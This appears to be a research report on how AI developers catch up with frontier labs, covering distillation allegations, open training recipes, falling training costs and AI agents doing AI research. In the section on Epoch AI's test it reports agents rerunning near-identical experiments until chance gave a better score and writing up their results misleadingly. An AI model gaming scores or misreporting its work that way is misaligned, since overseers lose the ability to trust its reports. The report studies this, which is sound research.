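Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. It calls the evidence patchy because the savings vary greatly from one test to another. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so a follower still needs tasks, graders and the systems to run them.

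In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens with millions of requests, often sent through intermediaries that hid their source. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and claims that it significantly shortened development times, but doesn't estimate by how much.

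The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but those two models came out after that period. The original V3 and R1 were also already available by January 2025. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which could explain some of the other models on the list.

The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3's weights less than eight weeks after Fable 5 came out, so data from the released model could have helped with post-training but came too late for most of the pretraining. The effect could still have been large, because post-training strongly affects how well a model codes and uses tools.

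Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to a US official in a November Reuters article, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

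Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is common. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples, and used these to improve a Qwen model. But many of the documents concern smaller models, and they don't establish how much distillation contributed to the best ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which made similar accusations, measured distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

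Both sides also have a stake in the answer. US officials want to protect American companies, while people close to the Chinese developers have reason to stress the developers' own engineering. The evidence supports the narrower claim that distillation helped, but does not establish whether it was the main cause.

If the US official is right, frontier weights would be more useful for training the next model than they first appear. Someone who holds the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow. The original developer can't block their account, or subtly alter the answers as the agencies advise American companies to do when they suspect distillation. The weight holder would still need to train the new model, and would need more than the old model's answers to get clearly ahead of it.

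### A comparison that would isolate the effect of weights

A fair test would use several teams with the same chips, money, experience and published papers. All of them could buy answers from a strong closed model, but only half would also get its weights. Giving every team access to the answers would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of distillation, which is training on another model's answers. Each team would then train a new model from random weights, and researchers would compare how long the teams took to reach a given score. A separate test could let the teams with the old model's weights continue training it, to measure how much of a head start that gives.

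The record contains no close comparison of how fast developers catch up with and without a model's weights. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 and sold access to the model but did not release its weights, and Meta took 23 months to copy it. Comparing that with the progress others made after DeepSeek released V3 would prove little, because chips, software and published methods had all improved in the meantime. The developers who used V3 also differed from Meta in experience and money.

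Cursor may offer the closest comparison if it carries out the full pretraining run that Robinson promised. It would have many of the same staff, tasks and tools as before, so researchers could compare the new model with a Composer model that used a similar amount of computing. If the new model were much weaker, that would suggest the Kimi weights had supplied something Cursor's team couldn't yet produce. If it were just as good on the first serious attempt, that would suggest a team can learn much of what it needs for pretraining by working on someone else's weights.

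## How much published recipes and open training software now supply

If Cursor pretrains its own model, it can start from other teams' code, data and training logs. How much these would help depends on how much those teams released.

### Four levels of openness

| Level | What the developer adds | What a newcomer can do | What the newcomer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model and the code to run it | Use it, fine-tune it, train on its answers | Nearly everything about pretraining |
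| Technical report | A written account of the design and methods | Copy the design and avoid the mistakes it describes | The code, the data and many of the settings |
| Training code | Working software with its settings | Train a similar model on their own data | Which data to use, and whether a run is going well |
| Complete record | Data, checkpoints, logs and failed attempts | Repeat the run and compare their own with it at every stage | How to beat the original |

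Most early open models were at the first level or close to it. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first OLMo model, notes that most earlier developers had released only weights and inference code. The main exceptions were Pythia and BLOOM, which also came with training code, checkpoints and data. Many releases still fall between two levels. NVIDIA, for example, publishes recipes and code for its Nemotron models but only part of the data.

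Logs and checkpoints matter because they give a newcomer something to compare a new run against. A newcomer who has only the code can start a run but can't tell whether a loss of 2.4 after 100 billion tokens is good. The original logs show what the loss was at that point in the original run. A similar comparison exposed SmolLM3's bug.

### The fullest public records

Olmo 3 comes closest to a complete record of how a model was trained. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to a separate dataset for each of the three stages of base training. Ettinger and colleagues also released the code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

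Published recipes also include details of how the training time was spent. The 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Base training took about 47 of those days, including restarts after crashes. Post-training took the other nine, partly because the team had to search for good settings. For one stage, it tried four learning rates at the same time, on 256 chips each. Another stage should have taken 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took five days, including at least one lost to stability problems.

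The $2.75 million does not cover most of the research. The team had developed the recipe on models with seven billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger one. A newcomer can skip much of that earlier work but would still have to handle crashes on its own cluster.

Researchers at Marin, a project that began at Stanford, typically open a public page for each experiment before it starts, then add the code and results, so failures stay visible too. Marin also trained a 32-billion-weight model. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3 and with Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model of the same size from September 2024, using the base version of each model, before post-training.

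| Group of tests | Marin 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 49.3 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Code | 30.8 | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 75.9 | 74.5 | 82.2 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 84.5 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| Questions without answer choices | 80.3 | 79.8 | 68.5 |

In late 2025, the best fully open models of this size still trailed a year-old open-weight model in maths and code. The Olmo team had used most of these tests to guide its decisions, which could inflate Olmo 3's scores. On LBPP, a coding test the team had kept aside, Olmo 3 scored 21.8 and Qwen 2.5 scored 40.3.

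After post-training, Olmo did better against models of its own size. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 70.9 for Qwen 3 32B, and 83.3 on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with Qwen's 90.2. Olmo had trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen.

Olmo 3.1 32B Think was much further behind the frontier. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as 13.9. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released the same month, led version 4.0 of that index with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. LLMBase doesn't state which version its figure comes from, so the exact gap is uncertain.

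Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* covers a much smaller model, SmolLM3, which has three billion weights. Of these records, it best shows how engineers make decisions, because it describes their mistakes in the order they happened. By the $6ND$ estimate, SmolLM3's pretraining took about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Kimi K2, which came out in the same month and was behind the best closed models, took about 15 times as many.

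### From 32 billion weights to a trillion

The Olmo models were conventional models that used every weight for every token, while most frontier developers whose designs are public have moved to mixture-of-experts models. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe how they rebuilt Olmo-core, the Allen Institute's training software, for mixture-of-experts models.

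The old software ran well on the 32-billion-weight model, with a model FLOPs utilization of about 41%. But it spread the weights over many chips, gathered them before each small piece of work, and discarded the copies afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, this meant moving many weights that few tokens would use, so training slowed as the team added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. The new software leaves each part of the model in place, sends the tokens to it, and exchanges gradients once per step.

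It can train models with 12.9 billion to 1.2 trillion weights on up to 512 Nvidia B300 chips. At the largest size, each chip did 858 trillion useful operations per second. If 512 chips kept up that speed on a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations would take

$$\frac{9.7 \times 10^{24}}{512 \times 858 \times 10^{12} \times 86{,}400} \approx 256 \text{ days}$$

A newcomer can therefore download software to train a model of frontier size, but would need several thousand chips to finish in a reasonable time. The 858 figure also measures only speed, so it doesn't show that a model trained this way would be any good.

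Tao and colleagues devote a section to approaches they tried and rejected. For example, they found that overlapping communication with computation can slow the computation by more time than the overlap saves. DeepSeek got large gains from overlapping the two, so someone who had read only DeepSeek's report might have spent weeks on an idea that didn't help on other hardware. Tao and colleagues also describe a fault they call Token Gerrymandering, in which the router's score for balancing work among the experts improves while the real imbalance grows. Their evidence for it is a worked example and a single training run.

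According to a note, five of the eleven authors, including the lead developer, did the work while at the Allen Institute. Such a note usually means they have since left. Much of what they learned is in the code and the report, where their former colleagues and everyone else can use it.

### What training libraries save

Olmo-core is one of several public libraries that contain this kind of skill. With NVIDIA's Megatron, an engineer chooses how many chips to use for each kind of parallelism, and the library splits the matrices and handles the exchanges between chips. TorchTitan, from the developers of PyTorch, does a similar job with PyTorch's own tools. DeepSeek has released narrower libraries, such as DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts on different chips. The Allen Institute's team added DeepEP as an option for groups of experts spread over several servers, and used it in a short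 test with 2.38 trillion weights. Frameworks such as verl and slime supply the same kind of skill for reinforcement learning.

Some of the gains from open training software take almost no skill to obtain. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, contestants have sometimes set a record by installing a newer version of PyTorch. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists one upgrade that cut the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds, or 2.4%. A later one saved 1.1%. On a training run that costs $173 million, a 2.4% saving would be worth about $4 million, if it carried over to that scale. An earlier upgrade made the program one second slower, so engineers still have to measure the effect of each upgrade.

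*OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a library for beginners that comes with a course, a tutorial on building a first model, and training guides. All this fits the prediction that skill gets built into instruments. But the instruments also go out of date, as Olmo-core did when its developers changed the type of model.

### GPT-2 for $48

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, shows how cheap it can become to reproduce an old result. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small public program that covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. One of its goals is to beat GPT-2's CORE score, an average across 22 tests, as cheaply as possible.

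| Date | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, original GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| October 2025, first nanochat | 8 H100 | about 12 hours | about $288 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | about $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | about $48 |

The 2019 and January figures come from a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. Willison gives the October time in *nanochat*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gave $48 in October 2026. RepoPilot, a machine-written summary of the code, lists a 1.65-hour run in mid-March, which would cost about $40.

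Karpathy's figures imply a roughly 600-fold fall by January 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. It had three sources. Renting a chip for an hour cost $3 instead of $8, which accounts for a factor of 2.7. An H100's peak speed is about eight times that of a TPU v3. That leaves

$$\frac{43{,}000}{73 \times 2.7 \times 8} \approx 27$$

for better software, methods and data. Data alone can make a big difference. When nanochat's developers switched to ClimbMix, a public NVIDIA dataset, the time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

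The NanoGPT speedrun has an easier target, roughly the loss of the smallest GPT-2. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time needed to reach it from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds in nearly 100 records, many of which saved less than 2%. Contestants could not have kept up by reading papers alone. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements it covers appeared only in the shared code.

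On 28 October 2026, Brunborg cut the time to 6.7 seconds. His program uses the machine's idle processors to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints greatly reduce the loss on text that repeats. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other sources that appear only a few times in the table's text, the record model had a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints.

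People working alone can also train models that score well above GPT-2. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) describes a project he wrote in the evenings, debugged on a gaming graphics card and finished on eight rented B200 chips in 43 hours. His model scored 0.384 on the CORE benchmark, compared with GPT-2's 0.257. He drew heavily on nanochat, whose own configuration at about $1,000 had scored 0.310 on older chips.

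### Why this says little about the frontier

Vergnes's run took about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took roughly 6,400 times as many. Multiplying his bill by 6,400 gives about $6.4 million, which many companies could afford, but this estimate leaves out the problems of training on thousands of chips, because he used one server. A run that large also has to split the model across servers, recover from frequent failures and supply every chip with data.

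Somebody repeating GPT-2 also knows the target score in advance and has public code that already reaches it, and a failed attempt costs less than $100. A frontier lab has to pay for finding a recipe that works as well as for the final training run.

Small-scale gains also don't always hold at larger scale. Brunborg's hints may help far less in a model that has already trained on tens of trillions of tokens and learned many of the same phrases. But some ideas do carry over. The Muon optimizer came out of the speedrun, and Moonshot and DeepSeek later used it to train their largest models.

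Old frontier models may become cheap too, but slowly. Suppose their cost also falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Taking the low estimate of $173 million for GPT-4.5's final run, repeating it would cost $1 million after

$$\frac{\ln 173}{\ln 2.5} \approx 5.6 \text{ years}$$

### The case that the barrier is falling

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how falling costs affect attempts to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. In the model, each actor compares what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. Once a leading lab has demonstrated the capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge lower the cost, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost again, but they only delay the spread.

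The GPT-2 rate gives a sense of how much time. If a capability costs $c_0$ today and is worth $v$ to some actor, the actor will want to acquire it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(c_0/v)}{\ln 2.5} \text{ years}$$

If the cost of training a model falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, as it did for GPT-2, an actor who values the model at a tenth of today's cost waits about two and a half years to train it. A control that doubles the cost adds $\ln 2/\ln 2.5$ years, or about nine months. Sytsma's framework is stylized, and the GPT-2 rate may not hold for other models, but the same reasoning applies to any steady fall in cost.

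Developing a new technique also often takes far less computing power than a final training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. But Scher adds that checking whether such ideas still work at scale takes more computing power, and that the skills needed to advance the frontier are rare.

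Sytsma's argument concerns a fixed level of capability, so it holds even if newcomers never catch up, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. It doesn't extend to training a better model than today's leaders have, since the leaders also benefit from cheaper chips and published methods. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes the usual view that rivals wear down an early lead by investing and imitating, but also discusses ways advanced AI might let a leader keep it.

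### Are labs publishing less?

The leading closed labs now publish less about how they build their models. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and training data mixture in its 2020 paper, but disclosed neither for GPT-4 in its 2023 report.

Open-weight developers have a more mixed record. DeepSeek's scores fell over time in Islam and Zaman's audit, yet its V4 report explains several hard engineering problems in detail. Z.ai and Reflection are similarly open about their reinforcement learning systems. A newcomer would otherwise spend months rediscovering these parts of the work.

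Developers are much less open about their training data and the resources that training took. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a low-budget attempt to match Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B, compares its costs with those of other small models. It estimates the costs of three generations of Qwen models from the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.2, Meta had published chip-hours, and for SmolLM3, Hugging Face had published the number of chips and the training time. A reader can use a token count to estimate how much computation the final run took, but not how efficiently the chips ran or how many attempts failed.

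Reports on larger models have similar gaps. DeepSeek's, for example, omits the delay used in its remedy for loss spikes. A newcomer can use such reports to build a system much like the developer's, but must run its own experiments to choose the data, tasks and settings. Developers that publish those choices in full, such as the Allen Institute, Marin and Hugging Face, have so far done so only for models well behind the frontier.

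## Whether AI coding agents can supply the missing expertise

A newcomer who has to choose data, tasks and settings by experiment could hand some of the work to AI coding agents, models that write code, run it and act on the results for hours or days. Engineers who train large models write code that runs fast, diagnose faults in running systems, and decide which experiment to run next. There is good evidence that agents can write fast code, much less evidence that they can diagnose faults, and mixed evidence on whether they can do research.

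### Writing faster code

The Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips built an agent called AuraKernel to speed up its kernels. Huawei's chips are a hard test for a coding agent because AI models have had far less public code to learn from for these chips than for Nvidia's.

As *SLAI T-Rex* explains, AuraKernel starts from a kernel that gives correct results but runs slowly. A mathematical solver chooses how to cut the work into pieces. The chip can load one piece while it computes on another and writes out a third, so the slowest stage sets the pace. In simplified form, the solver looks for the settings $p$ that give

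$$\min_{p}\ \max\{T_{\text{load}}(p),\ T_{\text{compute}}(p),\ T_{\text{write}}(p)\}$$

If loading takes 10 microseconds, computing 6 and writing 4, faster arithmetic saves no time because loading is the bottleneck. For ordinary matrix multiplication, choosing the pieces this way cut the running time by 6.55% before the agent changed anything else.

The agent then edits the code, compiles it and runs it on a real chip. It can't alter the accuracy test, and it may not move part of the calculation outside the section the team is timing. It keeps a new version only if that version passes the test and is at least 2% faster, since a smaller difference may be noise. When one approach stalls, the agent returns to an earlier version and tries something else.

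AuraKernel made the attention kernels 1.09 to 1.24 times as fast in real training. It made 14 simpler kernels 2.06 times as fast on average. The most improved of these became 11.9 times as fast; it had been processing the attention heads one at a time, which left much of the chip idle. Kernels already limited by memory speed gained only a few percent.

These gains sound larger than their effect on the whole run. If a kernel takes up a share $s$ of the time and becomes $k$ times as fast, the saving is

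$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The gradient step of attention took about 17% of the computing time, so making it 1.22 times as fast saves about 3% of that time. Communication took roughly half of the chips' time before the repairs, so the saving is only about 1.5% of the total. Most of the team's near-threefold speed-up must therefore have come from other changes, including the new way of dividing the model among chips.

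Agents have also beaten experts on better-known hardware. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a January 2026 result in which an AI system improved a GPU kernel used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better."

In each case, a program could check that the new kernel was correct and measure its speed. A newcomer with a working kernel and a good test can therefore use such an agent without being able to judge the code. That would have helped with much of the work the Shenzhen team had to do by hand, though somebody still has to supply the test.

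### Diagnosing a running system

An agent diagnosing a stalled training run gets no such score. It sees one incident, often with incomplete records, and may be unable to tell a wrong but plausible explanation from the right one until the fault comes back.

Direct tests of AI agents on training clusters seem to be rare. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. The system detects problems automatically and suggests where they come from, but engineers still have to confirm the cause. Its developers have begun giving AI agents these findings, together with the cluster's layout and past faults. They report, from preliminary experience, that diagnosis now takes minutes instead of tens of minutes. If the diagnoses are correct, saving 20 minutes per failure on a run that fails every three hours would recover 11% of the elapsed time.

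There are better tests of how well agents diagnose faults in ordinary cloud software. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) ran eleven models on 754 faults and found that agents could name the faulty component and the type of fault without finding all the evidence for it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 diagnoses and similarly found that agents that identified the source of the fault often couldn't reconstruct how it had spread between services. Agents that failed had often turned to services the fault hadn't affected, or had retrieved the decisive evidence and then ignored it. A prototype designed to catch these mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so better supervision can fix part of the problem.

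A diagnosis needs more evidence when the fix is expensive. Even if an agent had named tensor parallelism as the likely cause of the SmolLM3 bug, Hugging Face would still have needed its test runs before deciding to restart training.

Real bug reports also contain little information about the cause of a failure. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) collects 120 real failures from 11 distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). In 68% of cases the report did not mention the faulty function, and in 63% it had no usable record of the calls that led to the error. SmolLM3's engineers had even less information, and none of these benchmarks covers a training run like theirs.

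Agents can already fix simpler problems. In one of the research projects described below, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. This kind of help is useful to anyone renting hardware for the first time, but finding one chip among thousands that gives wrong answers is much harder.

### Choosing what to try next

Agents do well at research when they can test many ideas with little compute and get a score for each. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, such as deception and caving to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one GPU, and the trained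 model was then scored on a set of benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which exaggerates their improvement. But chance doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the winning methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models. The study is good evidence that agents can search much faster than people through ideas that take little compute to test.

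A score alone is not enough, however. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents also had a score to measure, but their work was compared with SDPO, a recently published post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one.

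On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for the fact that it made training slower. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear.

The follow-up is more informative for someone hoping to work from documents. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three matched the original result. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. The laser builders who worked only from journal articles had a similar experience. However, SDPO is only one method, and a later model may well succeed.

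In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results, rather than scoring them automatically. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

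The human reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

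Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of that work consists of raising a known score, the results of Chen, Wen and Kirchner are the better guide.

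### What separates a good agent from a weak one

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. In 153 runs, 18 models tried to cut the number of steps from 3,290. The best human entry needed 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

| Model | Weights | After 24 hours | Best result |
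|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 24% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 19% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 12% | 12% |

The best results come from runs of different lengths, from about one day to nearly nine, so the 24-hour column is the fairer comparison.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method like the human-made Muon optimizer, which cut the speedrun's training time by 21%. The models mostly found the same useful ideas but differed in how they tested them. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas after changing the recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice missed a useful change because of bugs in its code.

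In 42 runs, some agents also learned by doing the work that the same program with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time. This noise is smaller than the differences between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller improvements without using more compute. An experienced engineer would already have known this, but a newcomer might not.

The speedrun uses a model with 124 million weights, and the winning methods may not work in larger models. The ranking is also going out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are getting better at this kind of work and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

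### Getting a model to write down what experts know

Agents might also help by turning tacit knowledge into documents. A model can read records of what experts did and work out the rules they seem to follow. This is useful because asking experts to explain what they do often fails, for the reason Polanyi gave.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutors. They used 700 conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. GPT-4o read examples and wrote a list of steps for deciding how to respond. They compared this list with a guide from earlier researchers who had interviewed expert tutors.

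About 90 people without tutoring experience worked with each guide and then wrote their own replies. Those who used the model's guide came closer to the experts' scores than those who used the experts' own account. GPT-4o also scored the replies, although the researchers compared its ratings with those of eight experienced tutors. The model's guide mainly captured how experts phrase their replies, which is very different from the knowledge needed to explain why a loss curve looks wrong.

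Something similar could work for training. Suppose a lab has a record of every loss spike, what the engineers saw on their screens, how far back they restarted and whether that worked. A model could compare hundreds of these decisions and propose a rule, which engineers could test on the next spike. But a log, like the laser builders' circuit diagrams, contains only what people recorded.

AuraKernel already keeps a simple record of this kind. After each successful change, it stores the kernel's earlier measurements, how they shifted, and the edit that caused the shift. When it works on a kernel with similar measurements, it looks up what worked before. The Shenzhen team found that fixed libraries of advice could limit the agent on unfamiliar chips, so they had AuraKernel build its own library.

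Agents may also leave better records of failure than people do. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its result, which produced 1,601 documented attempts, most of them unsuccessful. In a single comparison, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17.1% for agents that couldn't. A lab that works this way gets an easily used record of the failed experiments that model releases usually omit, though the record is also easy to steal.

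### Does this narrow the gap or widen it?

Anyone with money can rent most of these agents. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. A company that can't attract experienced engineers can now rent agents to do some of their work.

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets an agent that can work on an optimizer for days, and no company can cut off their access. GPT-3's weights would have given them only a program for continuing text in 2020. The weights of a strong enough model therefore contain some of the engineering skill needed to train its successor. The agent can be weaker than the model it improves. In an early test by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with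 72% for the version Anthropic released.

But the leading labs can use the same agents, and skill is only part of what a newcomer lacks. By Tadepalli's formula, a newcomer that matches the leader's research labour but has a tenth of its compute progresses about 35% as fast. With only a fifth of the leader's skilled labour as well, the figure falls to

$$0.2^{0.55} \times 0.1^{0.45} \approx 15\%$$

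If agents made up for the newcomer's entire shortage of skill, it would rise from 15% to 35%, and its shortage of compute would keep it from rising further. If agents instead multiplied everyone's labour by the same amount, the newcomer would stay at 15%.

The leaders may also have better agents, because they can use a new model for months before releasing it. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If a private model gave the leader that advantage in all its research, a newcomer with equal staff and a tenth of the compute would fall from 35% to about 26%. This was a small pilot on one coding task, so the real advantage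 could be quite different.

Experienced staff are also more likely to catch an agent's mistakes. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, because the write-ups were misleading. A beginner might build a gain into a model without noticing that it came from repeated runs, which a veteran might catch. A model could learn how experts handle a frontier run from the logs of such runs, but those logs belong to the companies that have done them.

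For now, agents probably narrow the gap in software between leading developers and others, because tests can substitute for experience there. In research, they seem more likely to widen it, because agents are more useful to developers with good judgement, private records and spare compute, and the leaders have more of all three. This could change if agents became good enough to check their own work.

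Several measurements would help to settle the question.

| What to measure | Sign that agents narrow the gap | Sign that they widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers and veterans doing the same task, with and without an agent | Newcomers improve more | Veterans improve more |
| The best private and best public agents on the same task at the same date | Similar results | A large or growing difference |
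| The same agent with and without a lab's private logs | Little difference | Much better results with the logs |
| The time between rival labs finishing equally good models | It shrinks | It grows |

The last row uses the dates when training ended because labs may hold back finished models. METR's random assignment would suit the first row, although its pilot compared models rather than levels of experience.

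Larger tests would also show whether the speedrun results still hold. OpenRSI, a project to test research agents on real model development, plans a pretraining task that builds on Marin's experiments and allows about 18,400 H100-hours per run, or about $37,000 at $2 an hour. A post-training task on a Qwen model would use about 20,900 H100-hours. On the speedrun, Kimi K3 made a little under 60% of Fable 5's progress in the first 24 hours. If open-weight agents kept that share on the larger tasks, newcomers could expect much of the same help with serious training work. A much lower share would suggest that the leaders' advantage grows with the size of the experiment.
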